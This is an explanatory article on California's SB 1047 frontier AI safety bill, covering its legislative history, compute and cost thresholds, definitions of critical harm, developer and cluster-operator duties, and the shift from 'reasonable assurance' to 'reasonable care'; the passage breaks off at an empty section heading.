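# California's SB 1047: an AI safety bill meant as light-touch and received as heavy regulation

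## What SB 1047 was and what "light-touch" meant

Senate Bill 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, test whether their models could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and face enforcement by the state's Attorney General if they fell short. Smaller provisions would have protected employees who report dangers, required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, and begun planning for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

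Other states were also writing AI laws, mostly about how AI systems affect the people who encounter them. Colorado legislated against algorithmic discrimination, and Utah required generative AI systems to disclose that they are synthetic. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) pointed out that SB 1047 focused mainly on the development process instead. Its central duties applied before training and before release. Much of the later dispute began with this difference, because a duty that applies before anything has gone wrong can seem like ordinary prudence or like government intrusion into AI development, and people described the bill in both ways.

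### Author, sponsors and passage

Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represented San Francisco in the state Senate, wrote the bill. He had published an outline in September 2023 as SB 294. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, his office described a framework under which AI labs would test their most advanced models, tell the state how they planned to respond to any risks they found, and face "strong liability" for foreseeable damage.

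In Sacramento, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that promotes it and often helps draft it. The staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047* (2024), lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth movement. The first is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The bill also had support from people who were worried about corporate power. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, objected to an AI market "dominated by a handful of corporate actors" and welcomed CalCompute as a way to open it up, in remarks that Senator Scott Wiener's office published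 in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*.

| Date (2024) | Stage | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill in the Senate | |
| 2 April, 23 April, 16 May | Three Senate committees approve it | 9–0, 11–0, 5–0 |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 18 June, 2 July, 15 August | Three Assembly committees approve it | 8–0, 9–1, 11–3 |
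| 19 and 22 August | The Assembly makes the last amendments | |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| 29 August | The Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| 9 September | The bill reaches the governor | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

These dates and most of the tallies come from the action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Senator Scott Wiener's office gave different numbers, reporting the Assembly vote as 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and, the next day, the Senate vote as 29–9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists 48 ayes and 16 noes by name. Both Assembly counts add up to 64, so one member may have switched from aye to no after the first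 announcement. The journal records a similar late change on another bill the same day.

Resistance grew as the bill advanced. No Senate committee member voted against it in the spring, and only one senator did on the floor in May. By the end of August, the no votes had reached nine in the Senate and sixteen in the Assembly, even though Wiener had spent the summer amending the text to meet objections. Overriding Newsom's veto would have taken 27 votes in the Senate, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024), which also prints his veto message. The bill had twice received more than 27 votes there, but its 48 votes in the Assembly fell short of the 54 needed for a two-thirds majority, and no override followed.

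The bill also changed a great deal before it reached Newsom. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions: the original, ten amended texts and the final one. A statement about what SB 1047 required therefore needs a date. For instance, Wiener's office mentioned "reasonable care" in its first press release, but the legal duty to take reasonable care was only added to the text in August 2024. The Frontier Model Division, a planned state office that alarmed many critics, was removed the same month. Much of the public argument about the bill was between people who had read different versions.

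### The technical terms

A large AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers. The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) calls each one a "model weight", a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training uses huge amounts of data, and the total arithmetic it takes is called training compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part.

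The bill's main threshold was 10^26 computing operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. It defined a large computing cluster as one that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster with exactly that capacity would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold at its theoretical maximum speed. Real clusters run well below that speed, so they would take longer.

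"Frontier model" is a looser term, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Because it has no precise boundary, lawmakers use compute. A number of operations is easier to write into a statute than "dangerously capable", and more compute has tended to mean more capability. How well compute indicates capability became one of the deciding issues in Newsom's veto.

Fine-tuning means adjusting a trained model's weights with additional data, and it costs far less than the original training. The Assembly committee's staff compared the two using GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to leaked specifications that the staff thought roughly right, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenAI had indicated that a model's behaviour begins to shift after 50 to 100 examples of fine-tuning, or something like 200,000 tokens,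 which is about one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training data. This makes it hard for a legislator to decide who should be responsible when a small outfit changes what a very costly model does.

The question is hardest for open-weight models, which people in the debate usually called "open source". The developer publishes the weights, and anyone may download, run and fine-tune them. Outside researchers can then examine the model, which they cannot do with one available only through a company's website. But the developer cannot recall the copies or switch them off. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the safeguards on a leading open model could be removed with less than $2.50 and 45 minutes' work.

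### Four ways to regulate a risky product

Under licensing, a firm needs permission from a public authority before it can build or sell something, as with new medicines in the United States. Under prescriptive rules, a firm needs no permission but must follow a set method, as when a building code specifies the wiring. Under liability, a firm chooses its own method but must pay when its conduct injures someone. Disclosure requires a firm to publish truthfully what it does, and relies on customers, journalists, investors and courts to react.

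Liability and disclosure rules are market-friendly because they hold firms responsible for outcomes or for honesty and let them work out the rest. Compulsory insurance works the same way.

SB 1047 never imposed strict liability for catastrophes. Most liability for accidents rests on negligence, which is failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. California has had this rule for a long time, and it applies to everybody. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill cited section 1714(a) of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill". Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the damage. Under strict liability, a defendant that caused the damage pays even if it did everything right.

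Like other statutes, SB 1047 mixed these tools. The final text required developers to publish their safety plans with secrets removed (disclosure), exposed them to suits from the Attorney General (liability), and required them to hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut their models down (prescription). Licensing was the only one of these tools that no version of the bill contained.

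### Who called the bill light-touch, and on what grounds

Wiener used the phrase "light touch" early and kept using it. When he announced that the bill would cover only models costing at least $100 million to train, he said, "I want this to be light touch," the newsletter Transformer reported in *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. In July he told a reporter that it was "a light touch, basic safety bill", which Goldman (2024) quoted in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. He used the phrase again at a press conference, covered by Fortune (2024), two days before the Assembly vote.

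Senator Wiener gave his fullest reasons on 20 May in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024). He listed three stronger measures that "major voices in the AI space" had promoted and he had rejected: automatic liability for damage, a state licence before release, and a right for any member of the public to sue. He added that the leading companies were already doing most of the testing the bill would require. He also argued that the bill created little new legal exposure, since anyone injured by an AI model could already sue its developer for negligence. In his view, the bill defined developers' existing duty of care more precisely.

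In the first of these arguments, Wiener compared the bill with heavier bills he could have written, and on that comparison he was plainly right. The argument is weaker against opponents who compared the bill with having no special law at all. His argument from existing law addresses their comparison, but it was open to challenge in May because the bill did not yet use the negligence standard he invoked.

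On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) gave the label its best-known endorsement in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are computer scientists who won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, Lawrence Lessig is a law professor at Harvard, and Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley. They called the bill "remarkably light-touch" because it set up no licensing regime, required no agency's permission to train or deploy a model, relied on companies' own assessments of risk, and did not hold companies strictly liable if a catastrophe occurred. All four reasons were true of the text at the time, before the August amendments softened it further.

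But the four professors were judging the bill "relative to the scale of risks", and they thought the risks were very large. A reader who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe near zero can accept every item on their list and still find the bill heavy. Bengio (2024) repeated the phrase a week later in *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, a reply to the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li. A wider group of academics called the bill "light-touch and adaptive" in the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* because of what it did not prescribe.

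Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was among the bill's most active defenders. In his published remarks, he tended to emphasize the dangers of AI rather than how light the bill's requirements were. He told KQED for *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that people could support the bill without believing in murderous machines, as long as they worried about hackers or hostile states bringing down critical infrastructure.

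Supporters sometimes described the bill as both light and tough. Wiener's office called it "a light touch, commonsense measure" in a press release that also quoted Hinton on the need for "legislation with real teeth". The Assembly committee's staff wrote that the requirements were "not onerous", and on the same page praised "a strong framework for effective oversight". Wiener told KQED that he would not accept any amendment that made the bill weak. These descriptions are compatible, since a rule can ask little of a careful firm and be harsh on a reckless one. But an executive who was unsure whether a jury would consider the company careful or reckless had reason to focus on how harsh the bill could be.

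Brookings noted that critics went as far as calling the bill "authoritarian". In a letter to Newsom, published by the R Street Institute as *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, eight trade and policy groups said that some of the bill's mandates exceeded those of the European Union's AI Act. Bengio and colleagues had written that the bill was less restrictive than European rules. Both claims could be true. The EU had set its comparable compute threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, so its law covered more models, but that doesn't settle which law imposed stricter requirements on the firms it covered.

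### Four measures of a rule's weight

"Light" and "heavy" need to be split into more specific measures before anyone can test them against the bill's text. Four measures cover most of the difference, and a rule can score low on one and high on another. Ordinary negligence law is near the light end of the scale, and the approval of new medicines is near the heavy end.

To argue that the bill was light-touch, supporters relied most on the number of firms it covered, because in 2024 only a handful of companies could spend $100 million on training a model. Taken alone, that number is also the weakest measure of how heavy a regulation is. Negligence law covers every person in California, and few people call it oppressive. Drug approval covers comparatively few companies but governs nearly everything they sell.

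One way a law can be light-touch is by prescribing little. Negligence law sets a standard without prescribing how to meet it, whereas drug makers have to run trials of a set kind. Under SB 1047, as Brookings stressed, developers would have designed the details of their own safety plans, but the final text listed nine things that a plan had to contain.

Unlike a drug maker, who needs approval to sell a medicine, a developer would not have needed permission to release a model under SB 1047. But the bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The developer would judge that risk first, and the Attorney General could dispute the judgement in court. Some objections to the bill came from misreading it, but there was real disagreement about whether a ban of this kind works like a licence in practice.

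Negligence law mostly applies after an injury, though the prospect of a suit influences what firms do beforehand. Drug approval applies mainly before the first sale. Wiener conceded in his May letter that SB 1047 would let the Attorney General stop a company from developing or releasing a model before it had caused harm, but only after proving an imminent threat to public safety, which he called "a very high bar". Supporters who believed that a single failure could kill thousands saw some power to act early as the whole purpose of the bill, while for developers it meant that the state could take them to court over a model that had not yet hurt anybody.

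## Which developers were covered and what they had to do

SB 1047 applied to a firm based on the models it trained, regardless of its revenue, staff or location. In the final text the Legislature sent to Newsom, a new model was covered if its training used both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model.

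The dollar figures covered only computing, not salaries or data. The developer had to price the operations at average market rates for cloud computing when training began, even if it owned its chips and had paid less for them. It made this estimate itself, but the estimate had to be reasonable. Some estimating was unavoidable because the first duties applied before training, when nobody could yet count the operations.

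The state's Government Operations Agency was to update the two compute figures by 2027 and every year after that. It could not change the dollar figures, which would only rise with inflation. The legislature would therefore have had to amend the law to cover a newly trained model that cost less than $100 million.

### How the thresholds changed

The first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no cost test. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and any model reasonably expected to perform about as well on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. It also covered models that fell short on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability. The Legislature's 8 April version merged these criteria into one test, which covered a model if its developer had used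 enough computing to expect performance similar to or better than that of a 10^26-operation model from 2024.

The performance test probably referred to 2024 because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. A model trained with 10^25 operations in 2028 might match a 2024 model that took ten times as many, and the test would have covered it however little it cost. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics disliked this because the law could spread over time to smaller models. On 5 June, Wiener deleted the performance test and added the $100 million floor. MultiState also reported that some supporters of regulation objected that limiting the bill to the best-financed models made it weaker and meant it would not last as long.

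| Version (2024) | New models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance or capability | No amount of fine-tuning makes a new model |
| 8 April | More than 10^26 operations, or enough computing for similar or greater performance | No change |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | New model above 25% of the original's training compute |
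| 20 June | No change, but a state body may revise the compute figure from 2027 | New model from 3×10^25 operations |
| 19 August | No change | New model from 3×10^25 operations, if the cost exceeds $10 million |

The thresholds in the fine-tuning column determined who was responsible for a modified model. Under the early drafts, the original developer was responsible no matter how much someone else had changed the model. The bill's June text made the fine-tuner responsible if they used more than a quarter of the original compute. That rule was hard to apply to open models, whose training history an outsider may not know, and it allowed more fine-tuning compute for larger training runs. Someone who modified a model trained with 10^27 operations could have used 2.5×10^26 before taking on any duties. Two weeks later, the rule was replaced by a fixed threshold of about an eighth of that amount.

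The $10 million floor was added last. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin described it as permanent protection for the open-source community, since no agency could lower it. He also said a firm would have to use the whole threshold amount itself, so fine-tuning done by others before it downloaded the model would not count.

Most of these changes narrowed the bill, but one of the June amendments widened it. Earlier versions had exempted a developer from most duties if it certified that its covered model had no dangerous capabilities. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought it made little sense to exempt some very large models from a bill based on the idea that very large models are risky. The committee removed the exemption, so developers had to meet the full set of duties for every covered model.

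The committee's staff also estimated that the most advanced models in June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of the computing power set as the threshold. If that was right, the bill would have covered no existing model. Supporters who said it would affect only a few firms were therefore predicting who would train the next generation of models.

### Three examples

Applying the tests requires a price for computing. The sponsors' question-and-answer page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, described covered models as costing more than $100 million. If, for illustration, 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, a dollar buys 10^18 operations.

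A laboratory that spends $150 million on computing for a training run passes the cost test. That money buys about 1.5×10^26 operations, so the run also passes the compute test. The laboratory is therefore the developer of a covered model and has every duty in the bill. If the $150 million were its whole budget and $60 million went to salaries and data, it would spend only $90 million on computing, and the model would not be covered.

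If a startup had fine-tuned an open model for $2 million in 2024, the open model would almost certainly not have been a covered model, so the startup would have had nothing to check. Even if the model had been covered, the startup would have spent a fifth of the dollar threshold and used about 2×10^24 operations, a fifteenth of the compute threshold. Because it was below both thresholds, it would not have been a developer and would have had no duties.

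The original developer's position is less clear, because of what looks like a drafting mistake. The bill made developers responsible for a "covered model derivative", which the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described as any copy or modified version of a covered model. But the August amendments added the $10 million condition to the definition of a derivative as well. Read literally, the definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The startup's version would then be neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless the startup had also combined it with other software, which was a separate way to qualify as a derivative. The original developer would still have had to consider cheap fine-tuning when testing its own model, because the protocol had to address every kind of modification. A court would probably have had to decide what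 else the original developer was responsible for.

A firm that spent $12 million fine-tuning a covered model would pass the cost test but would not become a developer, because $12 million buys about 1.2×10^25 operations, well short of the 3×10^25 also required. Its version would be a derivative, and the firm would have none of a developer's duties. The laboratory that trained the original would remain responsible for taking reasonable care over the derivative. The committee's staff doubted this arrangement, writing that it was "not clear" that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety after that much training by somebody else.

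At the assumed price, 3×10^25 operations cost $30 million, so the $10 million floor had no immediate effect. It would have begun to matter if computing prices fell by two-thirds or the agency lowered the compute threshold. A threshold of, say, 10^25 operations would have made the $12 million firm a developer, but not the startup.

Falling computing prices would also have let laboratories train larger models without being covered. If prices halved, 10^26 operations would cost $50 million instead of $100 million, and a developer would need more than 2×10^26 to exceed $100 million. The cost test would therefore have made the bill lighter over time by the measure supporters stressed, the number of firms covered, because models of a given size would have dropped out of the law as they became cheaper to train.

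### What counted as critical harm

Nearly all the duties concerned one category of disaster, critical harm. A covered model or a derivative had to cause it or "materially enable" it. The final text listed four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them;
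- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, if its conduct kills or gravely injures people or damages or takes property, and would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence had a person done it (helping with or soliciting such a crime also counted);
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

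These are extreme events, and a biased hiring tool or a faked photograph would have fallen well short of them. But the definition was still vague, because the bill gave no number for "mass casualties" and the last item left courts to decide which other harms were comparable.

The bill excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The second was harm caused by other software combined with the model, if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to cause it. The third was harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had neither caused nor materially enabled. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* suggested that judges applying the third exclusion would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same harm without the developer's model.

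The exclusion for public information took several attempts. The February draft covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The Assembly committee's staff pointed out that this test might excuse a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since its maker could just as easily have stabbed people with a knife. In June the committee replaced the test with an exclusion for publicly accessible information. Its staff admitted that the new wording was also imperfect, partly because information found online might itself have come from another advanced AI. The final text therefore required the information to be available from a source other than a covered model. It also required that the information be accessible to an "ordinary person" because, as Calvin explained, a model might piece together a bioweapon from obscure virology papers that were public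 but usable only by an expert.

### Before training

Before the first training run, a developer had to put reasonable cybersecurity protections in place against theft, misuse and unsafe modification of the model. These had to suit the risk from skilled and well-funded attackers as well as ordinary ones.

The developer also needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model, and every derivative under its control. The duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, because the developer did not control them. The June amendments reworded the definition so that a developer could build the shutdown capability into its hardware rather than the model. Before shutting a model down, the developer had to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if a power company had come to depend on the model.

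The main document was the safety and security protocol. It had to set out protections that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care if they worked, and state its requirements precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. It also had to identify a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to explain how the tests assessed the risk from modifications after training, and how they addressed the possibility of someone using the model to modify models or create new ones. Finally, it had to describe how the developer would meet its legal obligations and implement the safeguards, when the developer would shut the model down, and how the developer could change the protocol.

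The developer then had to follow its written protocol and make senior personnel responsible for employees' and contractors' compliance. It had to publish the protocol and send a copy to the Attorney General. It could redact the protocol only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the Attorney General could demand the full version. If the protocol changed materially, the developer had 30 days to publish the update.

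The first draft, from February, barred developers from beginning training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The final text dropped this ban but still required developers to take reasonable care to implement other measures to prevent those risks.

### Before use or release

A second set of duties would have applied before a developer released a covered model or used it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. These duties would have covered even a developer that kept its model private and used it to write the company's own software.

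The developer first had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It had to keep a record of its tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Until August, the bill would have required developers to name the specific tests before training. The amendments moved this requirement to before release because, Calvin explained, testing tends to develop as it proceeds.

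The developer next had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place, and to make sure as far as reasonably possible that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting harm, back to the model. Finally, the developer could not use or release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A model with dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a weapon, might still be lawful to release if the safeguards were good enough.

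Supporters argued that the burden would grow with the danger. According to Transformer, Ari Kagan, who represented one of the bill's sponsors, said at the town hall where Wiener announced the $100 million floor that a developer's obligations would be "proportional to the amount of risk you're seeing". This was a fair description of the safeguards, but it was less true of the rest of the bill once the committee had removed the exemption for harmless models. A developer whose tests found nothing would still have had to give the state the same protocol, audits and signed statements.

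The ban on release also became firmer in June, so not all of the amendments to SB 1047 favoured the industry. Earlier versions required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee's staff worried that someone could read this as only requiring developers to try, and replaced it with a plain prohibition.

### After release

Every year, the developer had to review its protocol and re-examine its safeguards. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor annually. The auditor would report on whether the developer had complied with its duties, identify any failures and assess its internal controls. The developer had to publish this report with the same limited redactions. It did not need the auditor's approval to release a model, although the June version would have required that from 2028.

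The developer also had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's first use or release, and then every year while the model remained in use. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it. The statement had to assess the harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the company's safety protocol might not be enough. It also had to explain how the signatory had checked that the company was complying.

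The bill required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them. It listed four kinds: a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, the theft or escape of its weights or unauthorised access to them, a critical failure of the controls around it, and unauthorised use of it to cause critical harm. The first draft required developers to report some of these however small the consequences. The final text required a report only if the incident had demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

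The whistleblower rules applied more widely than the rest of the bill. A developer could not stop employees from reporting a violation to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. Employees were also protected if they reported a model that they had reasonable cause to believe posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be covered and nobody had broken a law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks counted as employees. The developer also had to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give each person who used it monthly updates on the investigation, and send the reports at least quarterly to officers and directors not implicated in them.

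### Rules for computing clusters

Separate rules applied to companies that operate large computing clusters, mainly cloud providers. If a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the computing for, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator had to repeat these checks each time a customer came back for that much computing, and keep records for seven years. It also had to be able to shut down the resources the customer was using to train or run models. People in the debate called these "know your customer" rules, the name for similar duties that banks have. To limit the collection of personal data, an operator could ask a corporate customer for company contact details instead of an individual's.

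### What the developer chose and what the state fixed

| Duty | What the developer chose | What the state fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The protections | That they be reasonable and in place before training |
| Shutdown | The mechanism, and when to use it | That it reach every copy the developer controls |
| Protocol | The safeguards and the testing procedure | Nine required elements, publication, updates within 30 days |
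| Assessment | The tests | Records detailed enough for others to repeat them |
| Audit | The auditor | Yearly timing, the report's contents, binding rules for auditors |
| Statement of compliance | How to verify compliance | The signatory's rank, the contents, the deadlines |
| Incident reports | Very little | Four kinds of incident, 72 hours |
| Whistleblowing | The design of the internal channel | Anonymity, monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors |

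SB 1047 gave developers the most freedom over engineering and set its most detailed rules for paperwork. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* rightly emphasizes that the bill prescribed no particular way to secure a model or shut it down. The text gave little support to fears that officials would design AI systems, but more to companies' fears about lawyers and reporting deadlines.

The final bill also gave developers more freedom over engineering than the first draft, from February. That draft required a developer to "implement all covered guidance", which included industry best practices and any standards issued by the planned Frontier Model Division. This would have let a state office fill in the technical details later. The final text only required developers to "consider" official guidance and industry practice. They could have departed from it, but they would have needed a good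 explanation, because a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared its protocol with those of its competitors.

### The protocol and the companies' own frameworks

The protocol resembled documents the leading laboratories had already written for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each described dangerous capabilities the company would test for, such as helping with cyberattacks, and the stronger safeguards it would adopt as its models approached them.

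On 21 May 2024, the day the state Senate passed SB 1047, governments at a summit in Seoul announced that sixteen AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France the following February, and to define the level of severe risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This promise went further than the final version of SB 1047, which prohibited only use and release, not development.

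Supporters emphasized that the bill's requirements overlapped with what companies had already promised to do. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made", and the sponsors' question-and-answer page cited similar promises companies had made to the White House. The Assembly committee's staff were a little more guarded, writing that the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement".

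The claim holds for the core of the bill, which required developers to write a plan, test for catastrophic risks, add safeguards and hold back a model that remained too dangerous. But the bill's oversight and reporting rules went further than the Seoul commitments, which left outside evaluation largely to each company's judgement. The commitments did not include an annual compliance audit, a signed statement to a law officer, a 72-hour reporting deadline or a whistleblower channel with monthly updates.

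Turning a promise into law also changes its effect, even if the wording stays the same. Under the Seoul commitments, each company set its own limit on acceptable risk and could later rewrite its framework without breaking any law. Under SB 1047, a developer could still revise its protocol, but the new version had to meet a legal standard the developer did not control, and the Attorney General could sue if it fell short. A laboratory that already did everything in its framework might have had little new engineering to do, but it would have had good reason to have its lawyers review the framework again before publishing it as a protocol.

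## How the legal standard became reasonable care

Most of a developer's duties under SB 1047 depended on how sure it had to be that its model would not help cause a catastrophe. The wording of this standard changed twice during 2024. The test in the first drafts was whether a developer could "reasonably exclude" dangerous capabilities. A June version required "reasonable assurance" that there were none, and the final text required "reasonable care", the only one of the three phrases with a long history in negligence cases.

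### The positive safety determination

Under the California Legislature's draft of 7 February, developers had to consider, before training a covered model, whether they could make a positive safety determination. A developer could make one if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, the early drafts' term for the ability to help cause a critical harm. The developer also had to leave a margin for safety and allow for changes that people might make to the model after training. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

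A developer that certified this finding was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. Under the draft, a model qualified most easily if it would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model outside the bill that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or than another model that had already qualified. Firms some way behind the leaders could use this comparison, but a laboratory training the most capable model yet could not, because no existing model would outscore it on every benchmark.

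The March version also protected honest mistakes. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, a developer that made the determination wrongly but in good faith still complied with the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other requirements. An unreasonable determination was not protected, and the bill was fairly exact about what made one unreasonable, more definite than anything in the final bill. The developer had to take account of any risk that another developer of a comparable model, the federal AI Safety Institute or certain other bodies had already identified by the time of release.

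A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model, but it needed a safety and security protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. So the phrase was in the bill from the start, and the June amendment only extended it to the exemption.

| Version (2024) | To escape most duties | To write an adequate protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | "Reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" |
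| 16 April | No change in the test, but renamed the limited duty exemption and made optional | No change |
| 5 June | "Reasonable assurance" that there is no hazardous capability | No change |
| 20 June | Exemption abolished | No change |
| 19 August | No exemption | "Reasonable care" |

The April text gave the positive safety determination a more modest name, the "limited duty exemption". It also changed "shall" to "may", so developers were no longer required to determine whether they could make the finding.

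The 5 June text added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". This ruled out the most alarming reading but left unclear how much doubt the bill allowed. Financial auditors use the same phrase for a high but not absolute level of confidence that a company's accounts contain no serious errors. That standard is demanding for AI developers, who cannot check a model line by line as an accountant checks a ledger.

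### The catch-22 objection

The exemption drew the best-known legal criticism of the early bill. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers faced "a perpetual catch-22". The coalition wrote that developers could not know a model's capabilities until they had trained and tested it, but could not train it until they had made a positive safety determination. By this argument, the bill would stop anyone from training a frontier model.

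The Senate committee's staff printed this argument in their analysis for the 2 April hearing and rejected it. Before training, the bill required a developer only to "determine whether it can make" the determination, and "no" was an acceptable answer. The staff expected that most developers would have to answer no. Those developers would then put the bill's protections in place, train and test the model, and try again to make the determination. If they still could not make it, they could release the model with safeguards, provided no unreasonable risk remained.

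The committee was right about the wording, but CalChamber (2024), reporting on the hearing the next day, again described the bill as requiring developers "to make a positive safety determination before initiating training". Two weeks later, a change from "shall" to "may" let developers choose whether to claim the exemption, which should have ended the argument. But in June the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) objected that the exemption would make developers "guarantee that their models cannot be misused", even before training. No version of the bill required such a guarantee.

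A weaker form of the objection was sound. Before training, the exemption was close to useless to the leading laboratories, the firms the bill mainly concerned. The coalition's catch-22 argument would have been stronger against the early drafts' ban on training while an unreasonable risk remained, because that ban did require developers to judge the risk of a model that did not yet exist.

The Assembly privacy committee's staff sided with the Chamber on 18 June. They quoted its argument at length and said it was confusing to ask developers to assess a model "before it exists", but did not mention that developers could also claim the exemption after training. Partly because of this objection, the committee abolished the exemption, which industry had complained was impossible to get. The good-faith rule attached to it was removed too.

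### From assurance to care

On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved amendments that replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". FastDemocracy dates the amended text to 19 August. Calvin said the standard changed partly because models can behave in unexpected ways, so a developer cannot foresee every harm. He also said reasonable care was already the most common standard in tort law, which lets people sue over injuries and other civil wrongs.

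"Reasonable care" concerns the developer's conduct rather than the result, which was the focus of "reasonable assurance". Suppose a laboratory tests a model by the best methods known at the time, finds nothing alarming and releases it. A year later, a hacker discovers a trick that makes the model very good at attacking power grids. Under a standard of reasonable care, the laboratory has a strong defence, because a sensible competitor would have done the same. Under the older wording, the Attorney General could have argued that a protocol that failed so badly had never given reasonable assurance. A court might well have rejected this argument, since the June text already said that certainty was not required. The amendment may have changed the outcome of few cases, but it gave developers a term with an established legal meaning.

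The reasonable care standard also partly replaced the protection for honest mistakes that developers had lost in June, because a developer that made a mistake despite taking reasonable care would not have violated it.

The ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" was a possible exception, because that clause of the final text did not mention care. Read literally, it could apply to a developer that had investigated the risk diligently but misjudged it. A court would probably have asked what the developer could have known, because negligence law also uses "unreasonable risk" in that sense. Still, a cautious lawyer could not have promised a client that reasonable care would always be enough to comply.

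### Negligence in California and the bill's four factors

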